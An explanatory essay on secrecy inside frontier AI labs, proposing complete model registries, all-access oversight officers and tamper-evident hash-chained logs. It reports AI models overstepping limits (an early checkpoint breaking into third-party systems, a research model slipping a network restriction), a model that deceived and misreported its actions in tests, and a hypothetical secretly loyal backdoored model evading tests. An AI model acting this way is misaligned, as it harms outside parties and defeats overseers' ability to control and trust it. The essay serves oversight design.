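# Complete model inventories and all-access oversight officers at AI labs

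## Secrecy inside AI labs and the two proposals to offset it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These labs hold secrets that are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Organisations have long protected such secrets by dividing work into compartments. Only named people may see the details of a compartment, and seniority alone does not grant access. This follows the need-to-know rule, which limits people to the information their own task requires. Formally admitting someone to a compartment is called reading them in.

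When an AI lab divides its work into secret compartments, few people know everything it is building. The AI governance literature contains two proposed remedies. One is a complete internal inventory of the lab's models. The other is an overseer with access to every compartment, modeled on the inspectors general who audit US government agencies.

### What a lab keeps secret, and why

A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. The weights are stored as a large file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A training run is one continuous job that produces or changes weights. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints. Further training on a checkpoint produces another model, so a lab with one well-known product may hold many related models, some of which behave quite differently from it. Lineage is the record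 of which weights came from which earlier weights.

Labs also keep their training methods secret, but these are harder to guard because researchers who leave still know them. Labs also say little about their unreleased models. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab that built it, often starts well before the lab announces the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the gap at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. The gap was at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company in an early version on 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April. Some internal variants are "helpful-only", meaning they lack the safety filters of the public product.

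In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known plea for tighter secrecy, writing that AI labs guarded their discoveries about as well as an ordinary start-up did. He thought thousands of people across the labs knew the most important methods, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers, and a Chinese lab could try to hire any of them. Yet perhaps only dozens needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and a lab could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them. The case for need-to-know access rests mostly on this difference in numbers. A spy service can easily find one willing informant among thousands, and when information is compartmentalized, any informant it finds can sell only part of it. For the longer run, Aschenbrenner wanted much stricter measures, including research staff working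 in SCIFs (the sealed facilities where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence) and several sign-offs before any code could run.

He also answered the objection that these controls slow research down. Labs put them off because a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone loses ground to its rivals. If every American lab accepts it, he argued, the country advances at 90% of its former speed but keeps a lead it would otherwise lose to theft. The comparison favors his argument because it assumes that without the controls everything leaks at once. His evidence that controls can work is also second-hand. People in quantitative trading had told him that an hour's talk could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. The threat of theft was real, though. The US Attorney General had recently announced an arrest over the theft of AI code from Google.

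### What the secrecy costs

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends compartmentalizing the filters that remove malicious text from training data. One team would look for spam and another for hidden messages, so that no insider learns enough to get malicious text past all the filters. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that this lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few researchers who do know the whole filtering pipeline.

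The same thing happens across a whole lab. Need-to-know rules keep teams from seeing each other's work, but they don't keep leaders from seeing all of it. So only the chief executive, a few deputies and perhaps the head of security have whole-picture knowledge, meaning they know what all the compartments together are doing. The people who might object to what the lab is doing as a whole see only part of it.

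An invented example shows how that could go wrong. Suppose that a chief executive wants a model that secretly favours him.

- The data team writes practice dialogues in which an assistant defers to a designated senior person whenever instructions conflict. Its brief says that corporate customers want a clear chain of command.
- The tools team builds a way to make a trained behaviour appear only when a certain identifier is present, for personalisation.
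- The testing team receives a shorter test suite with no staff identifiers in it, on privacy grounds.
- The infrastructure team installs an approved checkpoint in the coding assistant that all the lab's engineers use.

A conscientious person could approve any one of these briefs, but together they produce a model that obeys one man, behaves normally under test and helps to write the lab's next model. None of the four teams was asked to approve that combination, and none would have. Google's Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China whose privacy reviewers were shut out, suggests that the same pattern can occur outside AI. Four honest teams can also build something dangerous by accident if the people above them are too busy to consider how the parts combine.

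### Forethought on senior insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, makes the fullest argument that the danger comes from a lab's leaders. According to the study, labs will let fewer people use their models as the models grow more dangerous. The restrictions will bind employees, but a chief executive can demand an exemption, citing productivity or legal liability, and staff would find it hard to refuse. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need access and fewer will be in a position to notice anything wrong. The leaders could then conceal how strong their best model is. They could also order their AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person, and each generation could pass it on.

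Forethought concludes from this that the most significant threat comes from insiders, "especially senior executives", and that a lab's security has to work even against them. This conclusion covers secret loyalties and unauthorised access to models without guardrails. It does not mean that executives are more likely than spies to steal weights. Banerjee and Aarne, who consider tampering by any attacker, rank nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They still single out executives for scrutiny because executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and pressure internal reviewers.

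Both rankings are judgements unsupported by any count of incidents. The precedents that Banerjee and Aarne cite for unaccountable executives are Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, which were corporate frauds unrelated to AI models. The structural point, that the people who administer need-to-know rules are not bound by them, is harder to dismiss.

To counter this secrecy, Forethought proposes that several independent actors should know what a lab's models can do, including models used only internally. They should also know who is using the models, for what, and with how much computing power. These actors would include a significant number of the lab's own employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, government AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The lab would redact details too sensitive to publish, and auditors would have enough access to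 confirm that the redactions are fair and the rest is accurate.

Forethought also recommends separation of duties, under which different teams control different stages of a model's development. Forethought wants to stop anyone from acting alone while still letting many people see the work. Need-to-know compartments could look the same on an organisation chart, but they limit what each person can see.

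When Forethought wrote in April 2025, no rule required labs to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 and New York's nearly identical RAISE Act, both passed since then, require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to report on those risks periodically. Delaney and colleagues point out that the statutes set no minimum standard for the risk-management plan and give developers wide discretion over what the reports contain. In a heavily compartmentalized lab, the staff who write the reports may also not know of every model the reports should cover.

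### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, criticized the secrecy itself in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that by default, for some months, only a few siloed teams, the company's leadership and security staff would know such a system existed. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Outside experts might well catch an error, but few would be given access because each of them could leak the secret.

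Kokotajlo once thought openness was the greater danger, because announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and the Chinese government will probably find out anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If that case is typical, secrecy blocks oversight without stopping espionage. But it is only one case, and secrecy may still have gained the United States some time.

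Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the public would know what the latest systems can do, outside scientists could study them and criticise the company's safety argument, and the weights would stay under guard. This puts him closer to Aschenbrenner than the titles suggest, since neither wants the weights to get out. They disagree about how much harm the rest of the information would do if a rival got it. Kokotajlo thinks a published safety argument would contain mostly things that Beijing already knew from spying or that would not help it go faster.

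Acknowledging his uncertainty, he guessed that a new capability usually exists for three to nine months before it is announced. GPT-4's six months of internal use fit that range, but the six weeks known for Mythos Preview fall well short of it. Delaney and colleagues note that internal-only periods have become shorter recently, but they say the trend might reverse because a company may prefer not to share a model that speeds up AI research with competitors.

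### The two proposals

A model inventory, or registry, is a lab's internal record of every model, checkpoint and training run, including each one's owner, origin and use. Keeping a complete record is demanding because it must cover unreleased models, helpful-only variants and abandoned experiments that someone may later resume.

*AI Integrity*, by Banerjee and Aarne, proposes the closest published scheme to a complete model inventory. It calls for an audit trail of how a model's weights were produced, tamper-proof logs, and approval by several people before a model is used, with a record of who approved it, what tests came first and how the model should behave. It aims to catch tampering, such as swapping an approved file for a poisoned one, which a fingerprint of the weights would expose. A complete inventory goes a step further by listing every model at the lab so that someone can read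 the whole list.

The proposal for an officer has no canonical version. A search for one turned up only pieces, scattered over several writings:

- *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) describes a team, independent of senior management, that assesses how the lab manages risk and reports directly to the board of directors. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 86% agreed that labs should have such a team.
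- *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which is about a single national project, adds specialised internal audit beyond ordinary government oversight, a separate risk-monitoring team, and a board to which Congress would give binding authority.
- Forethought contributes the auditors with deep access.

An oversight officer's right to access any compartment has a model in government. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* describes a 2013 US Defense Department instruction that entitles the department's inspector general to all records, whatever their classification, once the staff involved hold the necessary clearances. Only the Secretary of Defense may block access.

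Together, these pieces describe a cross-compartment overseer, a person or office with a standing right to enter and check every compartment without an invitation from a project's leader. The overseer may copy records and question staff but does not direct the work, and answers to someone other than the executives who run it. That could be the board, perhaps through one of the safety committees that some labs already have, or a body outside the company. The Pentagon rule also shows a weakness of such an office, because the head of the department can invoke the rule's one exception. In a lab, that power would belong to the chief executive, the person Forethought worries about most.

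Neither proposal works well alone. The right to enter every compartment is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know how many there are, which an inventory can show. In the invented example, a full entry for the finished checkpoint would list the deferential dialogues, the identifier tool, the shortened tests and the coding assistant together, so a reader could connect them. But the lab's own staff write the inventory, and an executive with something to hide could have them give the entry a dull description or leave out the training run. Someone therefore has to check the inventory against records of computing use, ask engineers what they ran last month, and open some of the files. Only a person with the right to enter every compartment can do that for the whole inventory.

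### Leak and capture

Both proposals bring together information that compartmentalization keeps separate. A thief who obtained the inventory would know what was worth stealing and where it was, and the oversight officer remembers much of the same information. The arrangement can fail if the officer leaks information or stays silent about something that should be reported.

A leak here means that knowledge of the whole picture, or a large part of it, reaches anyone not entitled to have it, whatever the motive. It can come from a recruited spy, someone who talks carelessly, or someone with a troubled conscience.

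An oversight officer is captured when they come to serve the people they oversee. The chief executive may appoint a friend, or an officer who began as independent may give in to pressure. Capture can also happen more slowly if the officer relies on the executives for budget, information or their next job. Removing the officer counts too, because if the post is left empty or goes to a compliant successor, the lab's leaders are again the only people who can see everything it is doing.

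Precautions against one of these failures tend to make the other more likely. With five overseers, an executive has to win over all five, but a foreign intelligence service has five people to try and needs only one. With a single overseer, fewer people can leak, but everything depends on that person's character and job security. Having more overseers also protects less against capture than it seems to if the same executive appoints them all.

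Reporting to someone entitled to the information is not a leak, so an overseer who tells the board about the four teams' project is doing their job. Giving the same facts to a newspaper is a leak, even if the board would have done nothing with them.

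## What counts as a separate model in an internal registry

A lab that wants to list every model needs a rule for what counts as a separate one. Bank regulators faced the same problem when they had to define "model" for banks' inventories. Engineers use the word for a saved file, for the product built on that file and for a whole line of products, so two people at the same lab could count its models in good faith and get totals that differ by a factor of several hundred. The choice of definition matters to an overseer because a registry with broad entries does not show differences among the files or products grouped under each entry.

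### One lab counted five ways

A hypothetical lab begins with a long pre-training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The run saves 500 checkpoints. The lab then starts three reinforcement learning runs from the last checkpoint, one each for coding, conversation and cybersecurity. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Each of these runs saves 40 checkpoints. Finally, the lab distils each of the three resulting models into two smaller ones by training them to imitate the larger model's outputs, and saves each small model once.

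| Unit | Count | How the count arises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved checkpoint | 626 | 500 + (3 × 40) + (3 × 2) |
| Training run | 10 | 1 pre-training, 3 reinforcement learning, 6 distillation |
| Finished weights | 10 | the last checkpoint of each run |
| Deployed configuration | 20 | each finished model with and without safeguards |
| Model family | 1 | everything descends from one pre-training run |

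The list of 626 checkpoints is the longest and probably the least informative. Every row has a file name, a size and a date. The cybersecurity model's file is the same whether staff run it behind filters or give it a command line and an internet connection, so an overseer can't tell a harmless use from a dangerous one from this list. The list is also incomplete, because a model in reinforcement learning acts while it learns and can do something serious before anyone saves a copy.

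If the registry lists each training run as one model, ten runs make a list short enough to read in one sitting, and each run has a budget and a person who requested it. But this list leaves out the checkpoints saved during a run. Checkpoint 25 of a cybersecurity run may already be good at hacking, and an engineer can copy it and use it for weeks while the registry shows only one run in progress.

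Counting only finished weights also gives ten, but it leaves out 616 intermediate checkpoints and requires someone to declare the weights finished. A lab that relies on a model while continuing to train it might never list it.

A configuration is a set of weights together with the prompts, tools and safeguards around it. This is the level closest to actual harm. In the earlier example of the chief executive's secretly loyal model, an overseer examining configurations could notice that the coding assistant passes staff identifiers to the weights. But 20 is a low count. If the lab also offers each finished model with and without web access, there are 40 configurations, and if it runs every checkpoint with and without safeguards, there are 1,252. Engineers change configurations daily, and a list of the live ones omits any weights that nobody is running, however dangerous.

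The family name tells an overseer almost nothing. It covers the filtered chatbot and the unfiltered hacker alike.

### The early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, in January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanies a model's release, is dated February, so a January list of finished models would probably have omitted the checkpoint.

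As is standard in such tests, the checkpoint also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models. A list like the invented lab's 20 configurations would have missed it too, because all 20 are of finished models. To know about this case in January, an overseer would have needed a single entry listing the checkpoint, the missing safeguards, the test environment and the outside partner who built that environment.

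Anthropic found the incident late. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

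The same partner had built all four tests. If Anthropic's staff could have used a registry to look up every checkpoint that had run in that partner's environments, they might have reached the January transcripts sooner. But the registry wouldn't have shown which runs ended in an intrusion, so a person or monitoring system would still have had to read the transcripts.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the trouble with product names

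Some of the models in recent incidents have no public name. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest. Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the July attack on the software company Hugging Face. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes another unnamed OpenAI research model, which was still in training and was supposed to work offline. On 20 September it got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An overseer could not have found this model in a registry that listed models only after their training runs finished.

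A public name like "GPT-6.1" can also cover both a model that a lab is showing to customers and one that it has judged unfit for release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in internal tests the model deceived more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and continued with tasks without asking permission. Right after dropping that plan, OpenAI presented a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*.

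Cancelling a release does not delete the model's weights. The lab has a strong reason to keep the base model, meaning the pre-trained weights beneath the product, because pre-training is expensive and the lab can start a new reinforcement-learning run from those weights. OpenAI's public explanation covered the release but did not make clear what would happen to the base model. If the company builds a successor from it, a list of products would drop GPT-6.1 Astra and, some months later, add a new name with no visible connection to it. If the registry records which base model each model came from, an overseer could ask whether the deception came from the base model, in which case the successor may have inherited it, or from the reinforcement learning that the lab discarded.

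The same weights may also stay in use inside the company. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as telling reporters that the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that fails that bar could still be approved for staff use, so a registry should record the two decisions separately.

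OpenAI's documents mix several units. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, with safeguards adapted to each. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first covered one model, but within a month OpenAI had added appendices on two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a product made of always-on agents that run on Astra. According to the card, its comparison figures for older models "may reflect later versions of those models", so the same released name can refer to different weights over time.

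These choices are reasonable for a public document, but OpenAI has to be more exact internally. The card describes special protection for "Astra checkpoints" and safeguards for "Astra-based models", including encryption, monitoring and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. The company paused work that didn't comply, but it could apply such a rule fully only if it knew which weights descend from Astra and where they are running.

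### The units used in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models, a model begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the same provider later develops from it. The invented lab's three reinforcement-learning runs therefore add nothing to the count. It is debatable whether the six distilled models count separately.

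The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more fine-grained. Signatories must assess the gravest risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. The Code's examples of such changes, quoted in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), include "access to additional tools" and an "increase in inference compute", the computing power a model uses while it works. Neither alters the model's weights. The invented lab might therefore have only one model under European law and still have to update its report after giving that model a web browser.

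California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A small distilled model may fall below that threshold even if it does much of the same work as the model it was distilled from. Large developers must explain how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". They must also review their risk assessments as part of any decision to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". They send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

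New York's near-identical RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Neither legislature defined "extensively", and both let the developer decide how much modification is substantial. A developer could write an accurate quarterly summary without saying how many models it runs.

Kwon and Casper, who compared these laws as they stood in January 2026, identify three gaps in how the laws treat internal use. One is unclear scope. The EU Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think this brings in most internally used models, because building a model into such a system counts as placing it on the market. This reading is untested. They also note that the Code ties detailed model reports to market placement, so for purely internal systems regulators would mostly receive a high-level description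 of the company's procedures. These two points are hard to reconcile, because if internal integration counts as market placement, the detailed report should be due as well.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law, defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer". A company that never released a model could therefore ignore the bill's duties without violating its ban on non-compliant deployment.

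The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators assess a product at set moments, while a lab can retrain and reconfigure an internal system every day. They imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then receives daily fine-tuning and new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure under the company's own criteria. The assessed model can also fork into several variants with different jobs. This makes models hard to count, because a registry with one row for the January system could keep the same entry after the system has changed or split.

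Regulators still depend on companies to tell them which systems exist. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register and renew every two years, which gives the regulator a list of companies but not of the systems each one runs. A good internal registry wouldn't automatically give the regulator that information, but it would be an obvious first thing for officials to request.

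Kwon and Casper describe possible fixes without choosing among them. Regulators could attach duties to what a system does, such as handling sensitive infrastructure or running with reduced safeguards. This targets the risk well but relies on companies to report their own conduct. Regulators could instead use a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a model has used since it went into service. A threshold is harder to game, but it may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

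### When developers test again

The labs' own rules mostly take effect when capability increases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) summarises two of them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises risk reports on internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any internal agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of capability.

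A lab following either rule has to compare each new model with its earlier ones, so someone must first know that the new model exists. The comparison also misses some risky variants. Suppose a lab removes the safeguards from a cybersecurity model only as capable as last year's best. The new version does not advance the frontier, so a rule based on capability growth alone would not require a new assessment.

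OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power in parallel. According to the blog 4o4-ai, which quotes the system card, OpenAI tests Pro separately where the parallel setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". A registry entry for Pro should therefore show which of its results come from GPT-5.5.

### Charnock and colleagues on internally deployed models

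Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models as "models that are deployed within labs to conduct privileged tasks", whether or not outsiders can use them too. They reject the requirement, set by earlier writers including Kwon and Casper, that a system be available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the lab's research, development or infrastructure, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems on which the lab trains and runs its models.

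Their reason is that most of the danger comes from the work a model does inside the lab. If a model writes the code for its successor, an overseer needs to know how much freedom it has and who checks the code, and a public release changes neither. Under the older definition, a model would leave the category once it was released, even though it kept doing the same privileged work. Charnock and colleagues call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models" and treat them as a related but distinct problem, chiefly because outsiders find it hard to judge what such models could do if stolen.

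This definition improves on the older one for deciding which models' use to examine, but it is too narrow for a complete registry because it selects models by present use. The invented lab's base model might serve only as the starting point for other runs, and a shelved model may sit unused for a year. Neither would count as internally deployed, yet a thief would want both, and someone could put either into use with one command.

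Charnock and colleagues set out what a developer should disclose in a table with four categories, condensed here.

| Category | Information to disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Relation to public models (same family, fine-tuned, distilled); scores on public tests relevant to automating AI research; share of internal computing; large differences from public models |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the models work without human steering; what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
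| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how staff have tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily staff can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for employees; behaviours the lab watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many people have access, and at what seniority |

Under this proposal, developers would give the public high-level summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors. A developer that can't disclose everything would start with four items: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, its safety mitigations, and the human review of pipeline changes. Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

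They also considered asking for the number of internal deployments active at one time and how long each had been running, but gave both a lower priority. That may be right for a public report, since outsiders can learn little about danger from a total alone. An oversight officer inside the lab, however, must first know which models exist.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify such reports. They did not measure the costs of reporting, but they expect most of them to come at the start, when a developer must build and reconcile an inventory of its internally deployed models. After that, they think each report should be fairly cheap for a company that already writes system cards.

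### A minimal registry entry

None of the five units works alone, but a registry can combine them. In the simplest arrangement, the registry opens an entry when a training run starts and automatically logs the run's checkpoints under it. A checkpoint gets its own entry as soon as anyone loads it for anything other than continuing the run or routine scoring. Configurations are listed under the weights they use, and the family name is a search label.

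In the hypothetical lab, this produces ten entries, one for each run and its final weights. If engineers take out five intermediate checkpoints for testing, the registry has fifteen entries, and the other 611 checkpoints stay in the log.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Cybersecurity checkpoint 25; fingerprint of the weights file; every code name and product name |
| Parent weights | Last checkpoint of the pre-training run |
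| Other models involved | The coding model wrote some practice tasks; the conversation model scored the answers |
| Training run | Cybersecurity run; start date; computing power used; still in progress |
| Purpose and owner | Finding flaws in the lab's own software; a named team leader; the compartment |
| Configurations | No safeguards; command line; no internet access, last checked on a given date |
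| Uses and users | Six security engineers; one outside testing partner; dates of each use |
| Assessments | Tests run, on which weights and in which configuration; nothing since the command line was added |
| Status | In internal use; no release planned; who decided this; any weights made from it |

Lineage in the strict sense follows weights. The field for other models records other influences, since one model can also shape another by writing its training data or grading its attempts. Charnock and colleagues cite Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can transmit traits to one another through hidden signals in data. If the coding model had a secret loyalty, an overseer tracing only parent weights would find nothing wrong with the cybersecurity model's ancestry. Distillation raises the same concern more directly, because the small model learns from the large one's outputs.

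The entry records what the lab tested separately from what it runs. A good result for the filtered model doesn't cover the unfiltered one, and a result from before the model was given a command line may be out of date. "No internet access" needs a date and a check beside it, because the engineers behind Anthropic's four incidents also believed there was none.

A model should stay in the registry even if its release is cancelled. In a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, the entry for the finished weights would be marked "release cancelled, internal use" or "release cancelled, no use", and the base model would have its own status and a list of later runs that started from it. When a lab deletes weights, it should keep the entry and add the deletion date, so that models derived from those weights can still be traced back to them.

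Proving that no entry is missing is a separate technical problem.

### The objection that it would bury what matters

A real lab trains far more than ten models. If its registry recorded every run and every changed prompt, an oversight officer could be overwhelmed by entries about spelling correctors and failed experiments. An entry deliberately written to look dull would be easy to miss among 50,000 others. Staff also tend to fill in forms less carefully when nobody reads them.

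Recording less is a poor solution, because nobody knows in advance which records will matter. The January checkpoint looked like an early version in an ordinary test, and Anthropic could find the incident seven months later because it still had the transcripts. A huge archive can be workable if it is filtered first, as in Anthropic's wider search, where the first stage cut 481 million transcripts to about 2% of that number.

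A registry can record everything without requiring people to read it all if entries are sorted into tiers by capability and use. Checkpoints that nobody has loaded would stay in the automatic log, and weights in ordinary use would have a short entry. Models near the lab's frontier, models doing privileged tasks and models running without safeguards would get a full entry and the officer's attention. According to Charnock and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues proposed something similar for reports on internal use, with a comprehensive report after a large jump in capability and little more than confirmation that the last safety argument still holds after a quarter with little change. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer should report new privileged uses even if it believes the overall risk hasn't changed.

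The lab's leaders could use tiers to hide things from the officer, since whoever assigns the tier decides what the officer reads. An entry's minimum tier should therefore depend on facts that computers can record: the computing power used in training, the tools connected, whether safeguards are on, and whether the model can change code or data that will go into another model. Staff could raise an entry's tier but would need the officer's consent to lower it. These criteria would sometimes put entries in the wrong tier, in the way Kwon and Casper describe for any mechanical threshold, so the officer should also read a random sample from the lowest tier.

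Sorting by capability is harder, because the lab learns what a model can do only by testing it, and an early checkpoint has often had few tests. The cautious default is to give new weights the highest tier of any model they came from or learned from, until testing shows they belong lower. Checkpoint 25 would then start in the top tier if its base model was there, and so would all six distilled models, including some that turn out to be harmless.

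## How a registry could be kept complete and tamper-evident

A registry can mislead an overseer if someone left out a model or later changed an entry. Software can prevent most accidental omissions and make later changes visible to anyone who checks. Engineers call a record tamper-evident if changing it leaves a trace, which is easier to achieve than making changes impossible.

Studies by Forethought and by Banerjee and Aarne describe several parts of such a system, but neither proposes registering jobs as they start or comparing the registry with the lab's use of computing power. A lab needs to do both to show that its registry is complete.

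### Registration when a job starts

A large training run needs thousands of chips at once. Engineers get them through a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines and already records who submitted each job, when it started and how many chips it uses. The lab can have the scheduler create a registry entry from this information and withhold chips until the entry exists. The engineer only has to add the job's purpose.

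Opening an entry when a run starts lets the registry cover runs that crash or are never finished and models still in training, such as the OpenAI research model that reached a public chatbot. The scheduler fills in the start time and the number of chips, so those facts don't depend on the engineer's honesty, though the stated purpose still does.

The scheduler may not cover some machines, such as chips rented from a cloud company or a few test machines that staff log in to directly. The lab has to account for these in some other way.

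### Fingerprints of the weights

Each time a run saves its weights, the registry software computes a hash of the file. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Changing one weight out of a trillion also produces a completely different hash. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same hash or to reconstruct a model from its hash.

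Forethought proposes that labs take this fingerprint immediately after training, save it in several safe places and regularly check that it still matches the weights. Banerjee and Aarne would also check the models running on the lab's servers against the reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, an attacker who controlled a server might make it report a false match.

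A hash match proves that two files are identical, but not that the model is safe or that its training went as planned. A model that already had a secret loyalty when the lab first hashed its weights will pass every later check. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic mistakenly let the training signal act on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This mistake can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable while it does something else, and a hash check of the resulting files would not have detected it.

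Routine changes can cause a hash mismatch without any tampering. Engineers often store weights at lower numerical precision so that a model runs faster, and the converted file has a new hash. The registry needs a separate record for that file, with a link to the original.

Checking is hardest during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. Ordinary runs come out slightly differently each time, so an auditor who repeated one and got a different hash couldn't tell whether anyone had interfered.

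They also want labs to keep a signed record of each checkpoint that includes its data sources, training settings and test results. To sign a record, the lab uses a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. The signature shows whose key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may have been false when the lab signed it.

### Lineage links

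When a run starts from existing weights, the software copies the hash of those weights into the new entry. In the hypothetical lab with one pre-training run, an overseer could follow these hashes from a small distilled cybersecurity model to the larger model it imitates, and from there to the base model.

The links also help find missing entries. If a job tries to load weights whose hash isn't in the registry, either an earlier entry is missing or the file came from outside the lab. The scheduler can hold the job until someone explains where the weights came from.

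Banerjee and Aarne would extend these records to synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, by noting which model generated each sample. Cloud and colleagues discovered that models can transmit hidden traits through such data, and Banerjee and Aarne explain that this works only when both models derive from the same base model. In the invented lab, the coding model wrote practice tasks for the cybersecurity model, and the two share a base model. Lineage links would let an overseer pick out those tasks for close inspection and spend less time on data from unrelated models.

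### A log that shows later changes

The registry entries need protection too, since someone might want to alter a date or a description after an incident. An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits, so staff correct a mistake by adding another entry. The software includes the previous entry's hash in each new entry to make any edit detectable. The short log below uses invented four-character hashes.

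| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cybersecurity run starts from the base model | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run saves checkpoint 25 | 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | Engineer loads checkpoint 25 with safeguards off | a940 | 03bd |
| 4 | Run ends and saves its final weights | 03bd | e652 |

If someone later edits entry 3 to read "safeguards on", its hash changes, perhaps to 5f18, but entry 4 still contains the old hash, 03bd, so the two no longer match. A person with complete control of the log could recalculate every later entry to match, so the lab should regularly send the latest hash to several separate parties, such as the board, an outside auditor and a regulator. If they hold e652 and the rewritten log ends in a different hash, they know that its history has changed. They should also compare hashes to confirm that the lab has given them all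 the same log.

Each party needs to keep only 64 characters, which reveal nothing about the lab's models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting training data with write-once storage, regular re-hashing and copies in distant locations, and the same measures would suit a log.

With these copies, an overseer can prove that nobody has changed the log's entries since the outside parties received the hash. The chain can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that every event has an entry.

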